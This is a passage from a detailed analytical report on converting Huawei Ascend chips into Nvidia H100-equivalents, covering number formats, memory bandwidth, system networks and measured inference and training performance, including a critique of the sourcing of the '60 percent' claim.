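| 910C in INT8, reference in FP8 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 910C in FP16, reference in FP8 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 910C in INT8, reference in FP4 | – | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Moving from FP8 to FP4 leaves the 950's score against the B200 unchanged, because both chips double their speed. Its score against the B300 falls, because Nvidia designed that chip to run three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. This drop matters a great deal to a company that serves models in FP4 but very little to one that trains in BF16 or FP8.

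The choice also changes which Huawei chip looks better. If both chips use 8-bit formats, a 910C is worth about 1.5 times as much as a 950, one of Huawei's 2026 chips. If each chip uses the shortest format in which it can run a model reasonably well (INT8 for the 910C and FP4 for the 950), a 950 is worth about 1.3 times as much as a 910C.

The gap can look smaller when measured per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT about $20,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as many FP4 operations per dollar, but only 2.25 times as many FP8 operations. The 950DT price is a guess, but the B300's advantage per dollar is about 1.5 times as large in FP4 as in FP8 whatever the true price is.

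Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026. This estimate does not depend on FP4, because Epoch converts Nvidia's chips using FP8 performance. Epoch puts the difference per chip at "roughly 7×", which is similar to the FP4 gap between the B300 and the 950. The difference is that large in FP8 because Nvidia's 2026 output also includes chips from Rubin, the faster generation after Blackwell. Counting FP4 would make the difference larger.

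Lacking a number format could roughly halve the Nvidia-equivalent compute of a company such as DeepSeek. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, a leaked transcript has its founder, Liang Wenfeng, telling investors that the company had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. They calculate from the chips' ratings that 16,000 910Cs would equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips in 16-bit formats. If the 910Cs had to work in 16 bits while the Blackwells used FP8, the same ratings would give only 2,500 to 2,800.

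Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Blackwell chip equals 4.5 to 5.1 Ascends from the 950 series, so 16,000 of these Ascends would equal 3,100 to 3,600 Blackwells. Liang's figure of 4,000 lies between their results for the two generations. He mentioned the 950 series to the investors, so his estimate was probably a little high if he meant peak speed in a number format that both companies' chips support. The 16,000 Ascends would be worth fewer than 2,400 B300s if measured against the B300's FP4 rating.

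## Converting by memory bandwidth and by whole systems

Memory bandwidth usually sets the speed of decode, so a conversion based on arithmetic throughput can be badly wrong for that stage. A 910C counts as 0.96 of an H100 by bandwidth, compared with 0.76 by arithmetic throughput. A 950DT counts as about 1.2 H100s by bandwidth, compared with half an H100 by arithmetic throughput.

### The roofline rule

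Engineers use the roofline rule to work out which limit applies. Its name comes from the shape of its graph, a slope that ends in a flat top:

**attainable operations per second = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does with each byte it fetches from memory. Below a threshold equal to the chip's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth, only more bandwidth makes the program faster, and above it, only faster arithmetic does. The threshold is 591 for the H100 in FP8 and 470 for the 910C in INT8.

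Suppose a model has 60 billion weights stored in 8 bits each, which take up 60 gigabytes. To produce one token, a chip has to read all 60 gigabytes and do one multiplication and one addition with each weight. That is 120 billion operations, or two per byte read. If the chip serves 100 users in the same pass, it still reads the weights once but does 100 times the arithmetic, or 200 operations per byte.

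The table gives the time for one decode step, in milliseconds. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two.

| Users per pass | H100, reading | H100, arithmetic | 910C, reading | 910C, arithmetic | 910C's speed relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 0.06 | 18.8 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 17.9 | 6.1 | 18.8 | 8.0 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 17.9 | 24.3 | 18.8 | 31.9 | 0.76 |

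When serving one user, the H100 uses about a third of one percent of its peak throughput. The 910C's conversion factor stays at 0.96 up to about 235 users, when its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The factor then falls to 0.76 at about 295 users, when the H100 reaches its peak throughput, and stays there.

Operators can't always serve that many users at once, because each answer gets slower. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports test results from the benchmarking group MLCommons for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 in total, but only 32 per user. A company that sells fast answers will therefore run its chips closer to the bandwidth limit than one that processes documents overnight.

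The table also leaves out the KV cache, which the chip has to read separately for each user. If each user's cache is one gigabyte, every extra user adds 120 billion operations and another gigabyte to read. Ignoring the arithmetic on the cache, the program can then never do more than 120 operations per byte, so both chips remain limited by bandwidth however many users they serve.

The caches have to fit in memory too. After loading the weights, an H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for 20 such users, while a 910C with 128 gigabytes has room for 68. With that many users, the H100 would generate about 840 tokens per second and the 910C about 1,700, although each of the 910C's users would wait longer for each token. So the 910C could count as two H100s on this workload, or as 0.96 of one if each chip served 20 users. Operators usually spread large models over many chips, which changes these numbers,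 but memory capacity still affects how many users they can serve.

In prefill, a prompt of 2,000 tokens means 4,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits every chip discussed here.

### Conversion factors by bandwidth

The bandwidth factor is a chip's memory bandwidth divided by the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The table uses Huawei's announced ratings for the 950PR and 950DT. Its last column gives the number of operations per byte above which arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the chip's speed in 8-bit formats.

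| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Factor by bandwidth | Factor by 8-bit throughput | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 400 |
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 470 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.51 | 250 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.15 | 74 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 591 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 412 |
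| Nvidia B300 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 563 |

The 950DT has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 950PR but the same peak throughput. The 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026 count as about 379,000 H100e by throughput and 358,000 by bandwidth. The same number of 950DTs would also count as about 379,000 by throughput, but as 896,000 by bandwidth. An analyst who knows only that a company bought "Ascend 950s" can estimate their throughput fairly well but could be wrong about their bandwidth by a factor of 2.5.

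The 950PR has about half the H100's arithmetic throughput and about half its memory bandwidth, so its balance of the two is close to the H100's, even though Huawei sells it as a prefill chip. The 950DT is more specialised, because it reaches its arithmetic limit at only 250 operations per byte.

Versions of the same variant also differ. Nvidia sorts its finished chips by how well the compute dies work. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that Huawei sorts both the compute and the memory, and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute. The two versions of the 950PR fit this description. The smaller one has seven-eighths of the larger one's 8-bit throughput, memory and bandwidth, so its bandwidth factor is 0.42 instead of 0.48. The 950DT fits less well because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei lists the same 4 terabytes per second for the 96-gigabyte and 144-gigabyte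 versions.

At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 but far fewer operations per dollar.

### The H20

Nvidia's H20 has the largest gap between the two measures, at 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic and 1.19 by bandwidth. The 2023 US export thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could reduce the chip's arithmetic performance and keep its memory fast.

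By the roofline rule, an H20 running the 60-billion-weight model generates tokens 1.19 times as fast as an H100 for up to about 37 users, if their caches are small. The H20 then reaches its arithmetic limit, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and is almost seven times as fast from about 295. The H20 also takes almost seven times as long to process a long prompt. The choice of measure makes a large difference to national totals, since the 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk converted into 224,000 H100e would count as about 1.8 million H100e by bandwidth.

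Most services need both prefill and decode, so a fair factor lies somewhere between the two. If *p* is the share of its time that an H100 spends on prefill, then

**combined factor = 1 ÷ (*p* ÷ factor by throughput + (1 − *p*) ÷ factor by bandwidth)**

For a workload on which an H100 splits its time equally between prefill and decode, the combined factor is 0.27 for the H20, 0.49 for the 950PR, 0.71 for the 950DT and 0.85 for the 910C. If prefill takes only a fifth of the H100's time, the H20's factor rises to 0.50. The slower stage takes up most of the total time, so even a little prefill removes much of the H20's advantage in decode.

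Operators can avoid part of this penalty by using separate groups of chips for the two stages. For example, a company could process prompts on 910Cs and generate answers on H20s. Nexithon Technologies reports that separate groups work best when users care most about how quickly the tokens follow one another. Keeping both stages on the same chips works better when the first token has to arrive quickly.

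### Huawei's share of Nvidia's bandwidth

Epoch AI used both memory bandwidth and compute to estimate how much Huawei could produce with only Chinese-made HBM. By bandwidth, the output would be equivalent to 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4 percent and 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output. By compute, the shares would be about 0.5 percent and 1 percent. Measuring by bandwidth therefore roughly triples Huawei's share, but Nvidia would still ship more than thirty times as much bandwidth in 2028.

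The 2026 estimate covers only the 240,000 950DTs, out of 1.5 million Ascends, that Epoch thinks Chinese HBM could support. These chips count as 287,000 H100s at a bandwidth factor of 1.19, or about 121,000 at a throughput factor of 0.51. Because the estimate leaves out the 950PR and every chip with foreign memory, it describes what Huawei could keep making without its stockpile and smuggled parts, and it understates what Huawei will ship in 2026.

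Epoch splits the gap into the amount of usable memory each company has and what its chips do with each gigabyte:

**gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in performance per gigabyte**

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total compute | nearly 200× | about 100× |
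| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

In 2026, Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's, so almost all of the bandwidth gap comes from Huawei's shortage of HBM. This depends on Epoch's assumption that Huawei makes the 96-gigabyte 950DT. With the same supply of memory, Huawei could make only 160,000 of the 144-gigabyte version, which has no more bandwidth. Its share by bandwidth would then fall from 1.4 percent to about 0.9 percent.

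In Epoch's model, Chinese factories make much more HBM by 2028, and the gap in usable memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its earlier size. But Huawei's share of bandwidth only slightly more than doubles, because Nvidia's chips improve too. Nvidia's bandwidth per chip rises from 8 terabytes per second in the Blackwell generation to 22 in Rubin, while Huawei plans to go from 4 in the 950DT to 14.4 in the Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028.

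Epoch attributes the smaller gap in bandwidth to the "memory wall", the historical pattern of memory improving more slowly than arithmetic. A company three or four years behind therefore trails by less in bandwidth than in operations per second. This helps Huawei in decode, but not much in training or prefill.

### The Inference Performance Index

Memory bandwidth alone doesn't account for memory capacity, arithmetic speed or the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore combines memory, communication and operations per second in a single score, the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published on 9 November 2026.

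The index estimates how much work a chip can do on a modelled agentic workload and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. The GB300 is the version of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip used in 72-chip racks. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on the index, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The index also gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, though both use the same silicon.

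Those two results imply that a B300 in a group of eight is worth about 13 H100s. Its arithmetic and bandwidth are each only about 2.3 times the H100's, so something else must account for most of the difference. Memory capacity is a likely cause. If a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, a group of eight H100s has 140 gigabytes left for users' caches, while eight B300s have about 1,640, almost twelve times as much. The B300's support for FP4 could also increase the difference by shrinking the weights.

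Under a measure like this, a 910C could well count as several H100s, because it has more memory than an H100 and Huawei connects it in much larger groups. But its score relative to current Nvidia chips would probably fall. By 8-bit throughput, a 910C is worth about 0.3 of a GB300. To keep that ratio, it would have to do the agentic work of more than seven H100s, with slightly less memory bandwidth than one H100 and no support for FP4.

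The choice of reference chip therefore matters more here than for simple ratios. Replacing the H100 with the GB300 divides every total by 2.5 on the throughput measure and by 25 on the index. An impressive-sounding number of Huawei "H100-equivalents" of inference capacity could still equal a very small share of Nvidia's output.

That share may also be shrinking. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that agentic capacity has grown faster than 8-bit compute. If most of the extra growth came from Nvidia's large-memory racks, Huawei would need a similar improvement per chip to keep its share.

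### CloudMatrix 384 as a unit

Some analysts compare whole systems instead of chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work as one machine, and SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation chips. In the table, the CloudMatrix's memory and bandwidth are 384 times those of a single 910C, and the NVL72's are calculated from SemiAnalysis's ratios.

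| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Dense BF16 operations per second | 300 quadrillion | about 180 quadrillion | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | about 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | about 585 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | – | – | 4.1 |

SemiAnalysis concludes that Huawei's CloudMatrix more than makes up for having chips only a third as fast as Nvidia's by using five times as many. However, it uses about 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's system and 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis considers this a real drawback but not a limit on what China can build, because China has plenty of power and is short of chips.

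The result depends heavily on what counts as one system. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, twelve with chips and four with network switches, while Nvidia's NVL72 fills one. Sixteen NVL72 racks would perform about 2,900 quadrillion operations per second, almost ten times as many as CloudMatrix. With the same electricity as CloudMatrix, NVL72 racks would perform about 2.5 times as many operations.

The comparison also depends on the number format. At 8-bit precision, CloudMatrix performs about 600 quadrillion operations per second and the NVL72 about 360. But the NVL72 also supports FP4, a 4-bit format that doubles its speed to about 720. A company whose model works well in FP4 could get more operations per second from one NVL72 rack than from all sixteen CloudMatrix racks.

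Converting by whole systems gives the same total as converting by chip ratings. The 600,000 910Cs that Epoch counts for 2025 would fill about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems, each equal to 1.7 NVL72s, for a total of about 187,500 GB200s. Multiplying the chip count by 0.31, the ratio of the two chips' rated performance, gives the same figure. The system comparison adds information only if it shows how much of the chips' rated performance the network lets them use.

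### What the network has to do

Chips that share a model have to exchange results many times for each token or training step. While a chip waits for another's results, its arithmetic units may have nothing to do. If the waiting doesn't overlap with other work,

**share of performance kept = time computing ÷ (time computing + time waiting)**

Suppose 384 chips compute for 10 milliseconds in each step and wait for 2. They keep 83 percent of their performance and do the work of 320 chips that never wait. With twice as many chips, each computes for 5 milliseconds per step. If the wait is still 2 milliseconds, the chips keep only 71 percent of their performance and together do 1.7 times as much work as before. Weak chips lose more performance this way than strong ones, because a company needs more of them for the same job and has to divide it into smaller pieces. Adding up conversion factors assumes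 that waiting takes no time, or the same share of time for both companies.

CloudMatrix handles communication between chips fairly well on paper. Epoch AI reports that each 910C can send 0.4 terabytes per second to the others, and that the network is non-blocking, meaning all 384 chips can send at full speed at once. Each GB200 in an NVL72 can send 0.9 terabytes per second but also does more than three times as much arithmetic, so the 910C has about 40 percent more link bandwidth per operation.

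CloudMatrix also connects more chips over its fast network than an NVL72 rack does. When data leaves an NVL72 rack, each Nvidia chip's bandwidth drops to 0.1 terabytes per second, a ninth of what it is inside the rack. Matching CloudMatrix's 300 quadrillion BF16 operations per second takes about 120 GB200s, which don't fit in one rack. Huawei's design could have a real advantage on jobs that need constant communication among all of those chips, but it offers much less benefit on jobs that fit within 72 GB200s.

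CloudMatrix's larger network needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because the transceivers and two network layers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted these drawbacks, partly because it couldn't buy or make stronger chips.

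Equipment outside the chips can matter as much as the links between them. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran a DeepSeek model on eight B300s, with 512 active coding sessions. When they added shared storage for the sessions' earlier context, the same chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour, a difference that no one could have predicted from the chips' specifications. Without that storage, 60 percent of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations.

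### The limits of the Atlas 950

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 950DTs and was due in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei lists 58.8 quadrillion FP8 operations per second for 64 chips, so the full system would perform about 7.5 quintillion, or about 3,800 H100e. By memory bandwidth, it would equal about 9,800 H100s. Its FP8 throughput would match that of about 21 GB200 NVL72 racks, but its 950DTs alone would fill 128 racks.

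Its network is harder to compare with Nvidia's. Epoch AI gives these figures for the two companies' systems, with bandwidth counted in one direction:

| System | Chips | Link per chip | All chips can send at full speed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | yes |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | no |
| NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | yes |
| NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | yes |

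A non-blocking network for 8,192 chips would need very many switches and cables, so Huawei arranged the Atlas 950 in layers. Each rack holds 64 chips, sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which could be congested.

The 1 terabyte per second in the table is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. If every chip sends data evenly to all the others, seven-eighths of the traffic has to leave its pod. If the links between pods can carry only a quarter of what the chips can send, each chip can then sustain only about 0.29 terabytes per second. The quarter is an assumption, because Huawei hasn't published the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between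 two halves of the system. Without it, outsiders can't calculate how much the network slows a job that uses all the chips.

The design should suit mixture-of-experts models better than some other jobs. These models, which include many recent language models, consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts over many Ascends, so that each chip has less to store and run. Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96 percent of the messages in such a setup are only two bytes long. With messages this small, performance depends more on how quickly a chip can send and receive them than on the bandwidth of the links. But the software still has to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

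Somala and Bye point out that Nvidia needs such a large domain less because its stronger chips can keep the heaviest communication among fewer of them. Nvidia could build a layered network too, but its customers would also have to deal with speeds that depend on where each chip sits. Even Nvidia's 72-chip racks caused manufacturing problems, and Huawei has to assemble and maintain a system with more than a hundred times as many chips.

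## Adjusting for measured performance

An analyst who knows what share of its peak each chip reaches on a real job can correct a conversion factor calculated from data sheets:

**effective factor = peak factor × (Ascend utilization ÷ H100 utilization on the same workload)**

If a 910C reaches 35 percent of its peak while training a model on which an H100 reaches 45 percent, its relative utilization is 0.78 and its effective factor is 0.76 × 0.78 = 0.59. So 100,000 of these chips count as 59,000 H100e instead of 76,000.

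This correction applies only to factors calculated from ratings. If someone has timed both chips on the same job and found the 910C 0.59 times as fast, then 0.59 is already the effective factor, because the measured time reflects both the 910C's lower peak and its poorer utilization. Multiplying it by 0.76, the ratio of the chips' rated peaks, would count the lower peak twice and give 0.45. Dividing it by 0.76 gives the relative utilization, 0.78.

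### Where the 60 percent figure comes from

The most frequently quoted measured factor for an Ascend is 0.60. In early February 2025, several outlets reported that DeepSeek had tested the 910C and found that it reached 60 percent of the H100's inference performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* helped spread the claim in English. The article doesn't give the model, the number format, the number of users served at once or the response time.

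Most reports of the 60 percent figure trace back to AGI Hunt, a Chinese outlet. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* cites the technology sites Tom's Hardware and Wccftech, and says both relied on AGI Hunt. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* cites an article on AGI Hunt's WeChat account and gives the figure as "up to 60 percent". That wording would make 60 percent the maximum, but Tom's Hardware reported that hand-tuned software could improve on it.

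It is also unclear who at DeepSeek made the claim. Tom's Hardware and TrendForce name only "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin", and they quote him on the reliability of Chinese chips in long training runs, not on the 60 percent figure. He probably didn't work at DeepSeek. Nine months earlier, Hyperbolic (2024), an American company that sells access to AI computing, had introduced him as its co-founder and chief technology officer.

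Nobody seems to have published the test in a form others could check. xpu.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* describes the DeepSeek reports behind the figure as "since-deleted" and the details as unavailable. It says 60 percent is consistent with the ratio of the two chips' peak BF16 speeds, but the ratings now available put that ratio at 76 percent or more.

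Without details of the test, we can infer little from the figure about how well the 910C uses its hardware. If the test was mostly prefill and both chips worked in 8 bits, the peak factor was 0.76, and the 910C's utilization was about 0.79 times the H100's. If the 910C ran in 16 bits against an H100 in FP8, the peak factor was 0.38, and the 910C's utilization was about 1.6 times the H100's. If memory bandwidth set the speed, the bandwidth factor was 0.96, and the 910C used its bandwidth 0.63 times as well as the H100.

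The claim has nevertheless become a standard description of the chip. In mid-2026, Tom's Hardware was still citing roughly 60 percent from "earlier DeepSeek testing". A factor of 0.60 for the 910C in inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is a second-hand report of an unpublished test on early 2025 software.

### Three versions in one article

McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations states the DeepSeek result in three ways:

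- The 910C performs "60 percent as well" as the H100, which gives a factor of 0.60.
- The H100 is "60 percent better" than the 910C, which gives 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.625.
- The 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H200.

The first two differ only slightly. If the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, then the H100 performs 67 percent better than the 910C, rather than 60 percent better.

Using the H200 instead of the H100 as the baseline can matter more. The two chips are equally fast on jobs limited only by arithmetic, but when memory bandwidth sets the speed, a chip that is 60 percent as fast as an H200 is 86 percent as fast as an H100.

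McGuire also uses the figure for the wrong workload. He cites it as evidence that the H200 is far better at training than any other chip available in China, but the press reported it as an inference result. It therefore doesn't support his claim about training, though he may well be right, as the Ascends have a worse record there.

His production totals don't depend on measured performance, because he calculates them from advertised total processing performance. He uses the 60 percent figure only to argue that the real American lead is larger. A chip with 80 percent of the H200's rating and 60 percent of its measured speed would have 0.75 times its utilization, so the correction would cut each 910C's score by a quarter, from 0.80 to 0.60. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.60 would give 0.48, which wrongly discounts the chip twice for its lower rating.

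### Huawei's tests on the CloudMatrix 384

The best-documented speeds for the 910C come from the June 2025 paper by Zuo and other engineers at Huawei and SiliconFlow. They ran their INT8 version of DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix. They used 96 for prefill, in groups of 16, and the other 160 for decode.

The headline figure for prefill, 6,688 tokens per second per chip with prompts of 4,096 tokens, is a projection that assumes every expert in the mixture-of-experts model gets an equal share of tokens. In practice, some experts receive more than others, and the chips that hold the less used ones have to wait. With the actual imbalance, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second, 15 percent fewer.

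In decode, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second while serving 96 users, each with about 4,096 tokens of earlier text. Each user received a token every 49.4 milliseconds, just under the engineers' 50-millisecond limit. The result relies on multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses an extra token at each step and then checks it. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70 percent of the guesses were right, so each step produced 1.7 tokens on average. Less predictable text would yield fewer tokens per step.

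The engineers took the Nvidia results from others instead of running the chips themselves. The H100 results came from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and the results for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia cut down for China, came from DeepSeek. The table shows the 910C's speed divided by the speed of each Nvidia chip. Speeds are in tokens per second per chip.

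| Stage and conditions | 910C | Nvidia chip | Nvidia speed | 910C's relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, actual balance | 5,655 | H100 | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Prefill, perfect balance | 6,688 | H100 | 7,417 | 0.90 |
| Prefill, perfect balance | 6,688 | H800, test run | 7,839 | 0.85 |
| Prefill, actual balance | 5,655 | H800, live service | 4,026 | 1.40 |
| Decode | 1,943 | H100 | 2,172 | 0.89 |
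| Decode | 1,943 | H800, test run | 2,325 | 0.84 |
| Decode | 1,943 | H800, live service | 1,850 | 1.05 |

Per chip, the 910C was about 10 percent slower than the H100, although Tom's Hardware reported that the CloudMatrix outpaced both the H800 and the H100. The 910C outperforms only DeepSeek's live service, and that comparison is unequal because live traffic is uneven, unlike the load in a test.

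That is still much better than 60 percent, and better than the ratings would predict for prefill. The decode comparison isn't exact, because the H100s served 128 users and took about 55.6 milliseconds per token, which would have broken the 50-millisecond limit. Within that limit, they would probably have served fewer users and produced fewer tokens, so the 910C's relative speed of 0.89 may be slightly low.

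### What the efficiency claim means

Zuo and colleagues emphasise efficiency more than speed. In prefill, the 910C processed 3.76 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of its peak throughput, compared with 3.18 for the H100. In decode, the figures were 1.29 and 1.10. By this measure, the 910C was 18 percent more efficient in prefill and 17 percent more efficient in decode. Putting the prefill result into the formula gives 0.76 × 1.18 = 0.90, the same factor as dividing the 910C's prefill speed by the H100's.

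The claim is therefore true, but a chip can also score well on this measure because its rated peak throughput is low. In decode with few users, Nvidia's H20 could generate tokens only 19 percent faster than the H100, but almost eight times as many per unit of rated throughput.

The 910C benefits from the same effect to a smaller degree, since it has about 26 percent more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the H100. Dividing decode speed by memory bandwidth instead gives 607 tokens per second for each terabyte per second on the 910C and 648 on the H100, so by this measure the 910C used its hardware about 6 percent less efficiently.

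Tests of single operations also suggest that the 910C reaches roughly the same share of its peak performance as Nvidia's chips. In the attention step, where the model relates each token to the earlier text, one 910C die reached 65.4 percent of its peak arithmetic throughput when arithmetic was the bottleneck, compared with 66.7 percent for an H800. When memory bandwidth was the bottleneck, the 910C die reached 84.1 percent of its peak bandwidth and the H800 reached 89.6 percent. For large INT8 matrix multiplications, the 910C die reached between 77 and 83 percent of its peak throughput.

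None of these ratios is above 1, so something outside the compute dies probably explains the 910C's good result on the whole model, and the network is a strong candidate. With the experts spread over 256 dies, the CloudMatrix took 152 microseconds to send tokens to the experts and 149 to collect the results. DeepSeek's software took 194 and 360 microseconds on 256 H800s. Zuo and colleagues found further evidence when they overlapped communication with computation, which raised decode speed by 6 to 9 percent on the CloudMatrix. SGLang's developers had reported a 35 percent gain on H100s, which spent more time waiting for communication.

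A factor of 0.9 therefore applies to a 910C in a CloudMatrix, serving a model that needs a lot of communication between chips. The factor could be lower for the same chip in an ordinary eight-chip server, or running a model that fits on a few chips.

The factor also depends on how the operator runs the service. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, a 910C generated 2,733 tokens per second. With 4,096-token prompts and a limit of 15 milliseconds per token, it could serve only eight users at once and generated 538 tokens per second. Dividing these speeds by the H100's 2,172 would give factors of 1.26 and 0.25, but neither would be valid because the H100's speed was measured under different conditions.

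### Training utilization

For training, engineers usually report model FLOPS utilization (MFU), the operations per second that the model itself requires divided by the chips' combined peak. Huawei reported an MFU of about 30 percent for a tuned run of its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which it trained in BF16 on up to 16,384 H100s. Huawei's figure is 0.70 to 0.79 times Meta's, and multiplying the 910C's peak factor of 0.76 by that ratio gives an effective factor of 0.53 to 0.60.

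But the formula requires the same workload, and these two runs were very different. Llama 3 uses all its parameters for every token. Zuo and colleagues report that Huawei's model, a mixture of experts, has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them per token. Moving tokens between experts takes time on any hardware, so the model probably accounts for part of the Ascends' lower utilization. However, Meta used more than twice as many chips, which tends to lower utilization, so H100s might have done better in a cluster the size of Huawei's.

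The choice of peak rating can also distort the ratio. A 910B that does 94 trillion useful operations per second has an MFU of 30 percent if its peak is rated at 313 trillion, and 23.5 percent if its peak is rated at 400 trillion. An analyst who takes the MFU from one source and the peak factor from another may combine two different ratings and get a factor almost 30 percent too high.

MFU also usually leaves out the time a cluster loses to failures and restarts. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that a large Chinese cluster makes progress 40 to 75 percent of the time. At an MFU of 30 percent, the chips would deliver 12 to 22.5 percent of their peak over the whole run. Nvidia clusters fail as well, so only the difference in lost time should lower the conversion factor. Nobody has published comparable figures for both.

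Early Ascend users had serious trouble of this kind. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek struggled to complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, but had more success using the chips for inference. A conversion factor based on training speed would have been of little use to DeepSeek at that point.

Chinese chips have since completed larger jobs. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, the Chinese company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Meituan reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek models of the same size on at least 1,000 910Cs. Post-training is the later and less demanding stage of training.

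Neither run provides a second measurement of utilization. Meituan didn't disclose how long the training took or how well it used the chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate 33 days on 50,000 chips, probably of the 910B class, but they assume Huawei's 30 percent utilization figure, so using their estimate to confirm that figure would be circular.

### DeepSeek V4 on the 950DT

Evidence on the newer 950DT is more limited. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), examines how the chip runs DeepSeek V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026 and designed partly for inference on Ascend chips. The article uses a trace of the smaller Flash version of the model, which records what each part of the hardware is doing at each moment.

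The trace suggests that Huawei's software is good. It kept the 950DT's matrix and vector cores busy at the same time, overlapped communication with computation, and moved some scheduling onto a small processor beside the main cores so that the chip didn't have to wait for the server. Shan and colleagues found that only Huawei's and Nvidia's software properly supported DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release. Only Nvidia's software had properly supported DeepSeek's previous generation when it was released.

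Good overlap should raise utilization, but the trace doesn't include a speed relative to any Nvidia chip. As of June 2026, Shan and colleagues had speed figures for Huawei and planned to publish a comparison with the H200 and B200, using the same test program for all three.

Huawei's own V4 benchmarks are hard to use in the meantime, because they give the time for each decode step. A step can produce several tokens if the model's guesses are right:

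**tokens per second for each user = tokens accepted per step ÷ seconds per step**

At 40 milliseconds per step, a model generates 50 tokens per second if it accepts two tokens per step, but 37.5 if it accepts 1.5. Shan and colleagues call Huawei's method elegant because each customer can enter the acceptance rate for its own work. To compare the result with an Nvidia chip's, an analyst has to assume the same number of accepted tokens per step for both.

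### The four-to-one remark

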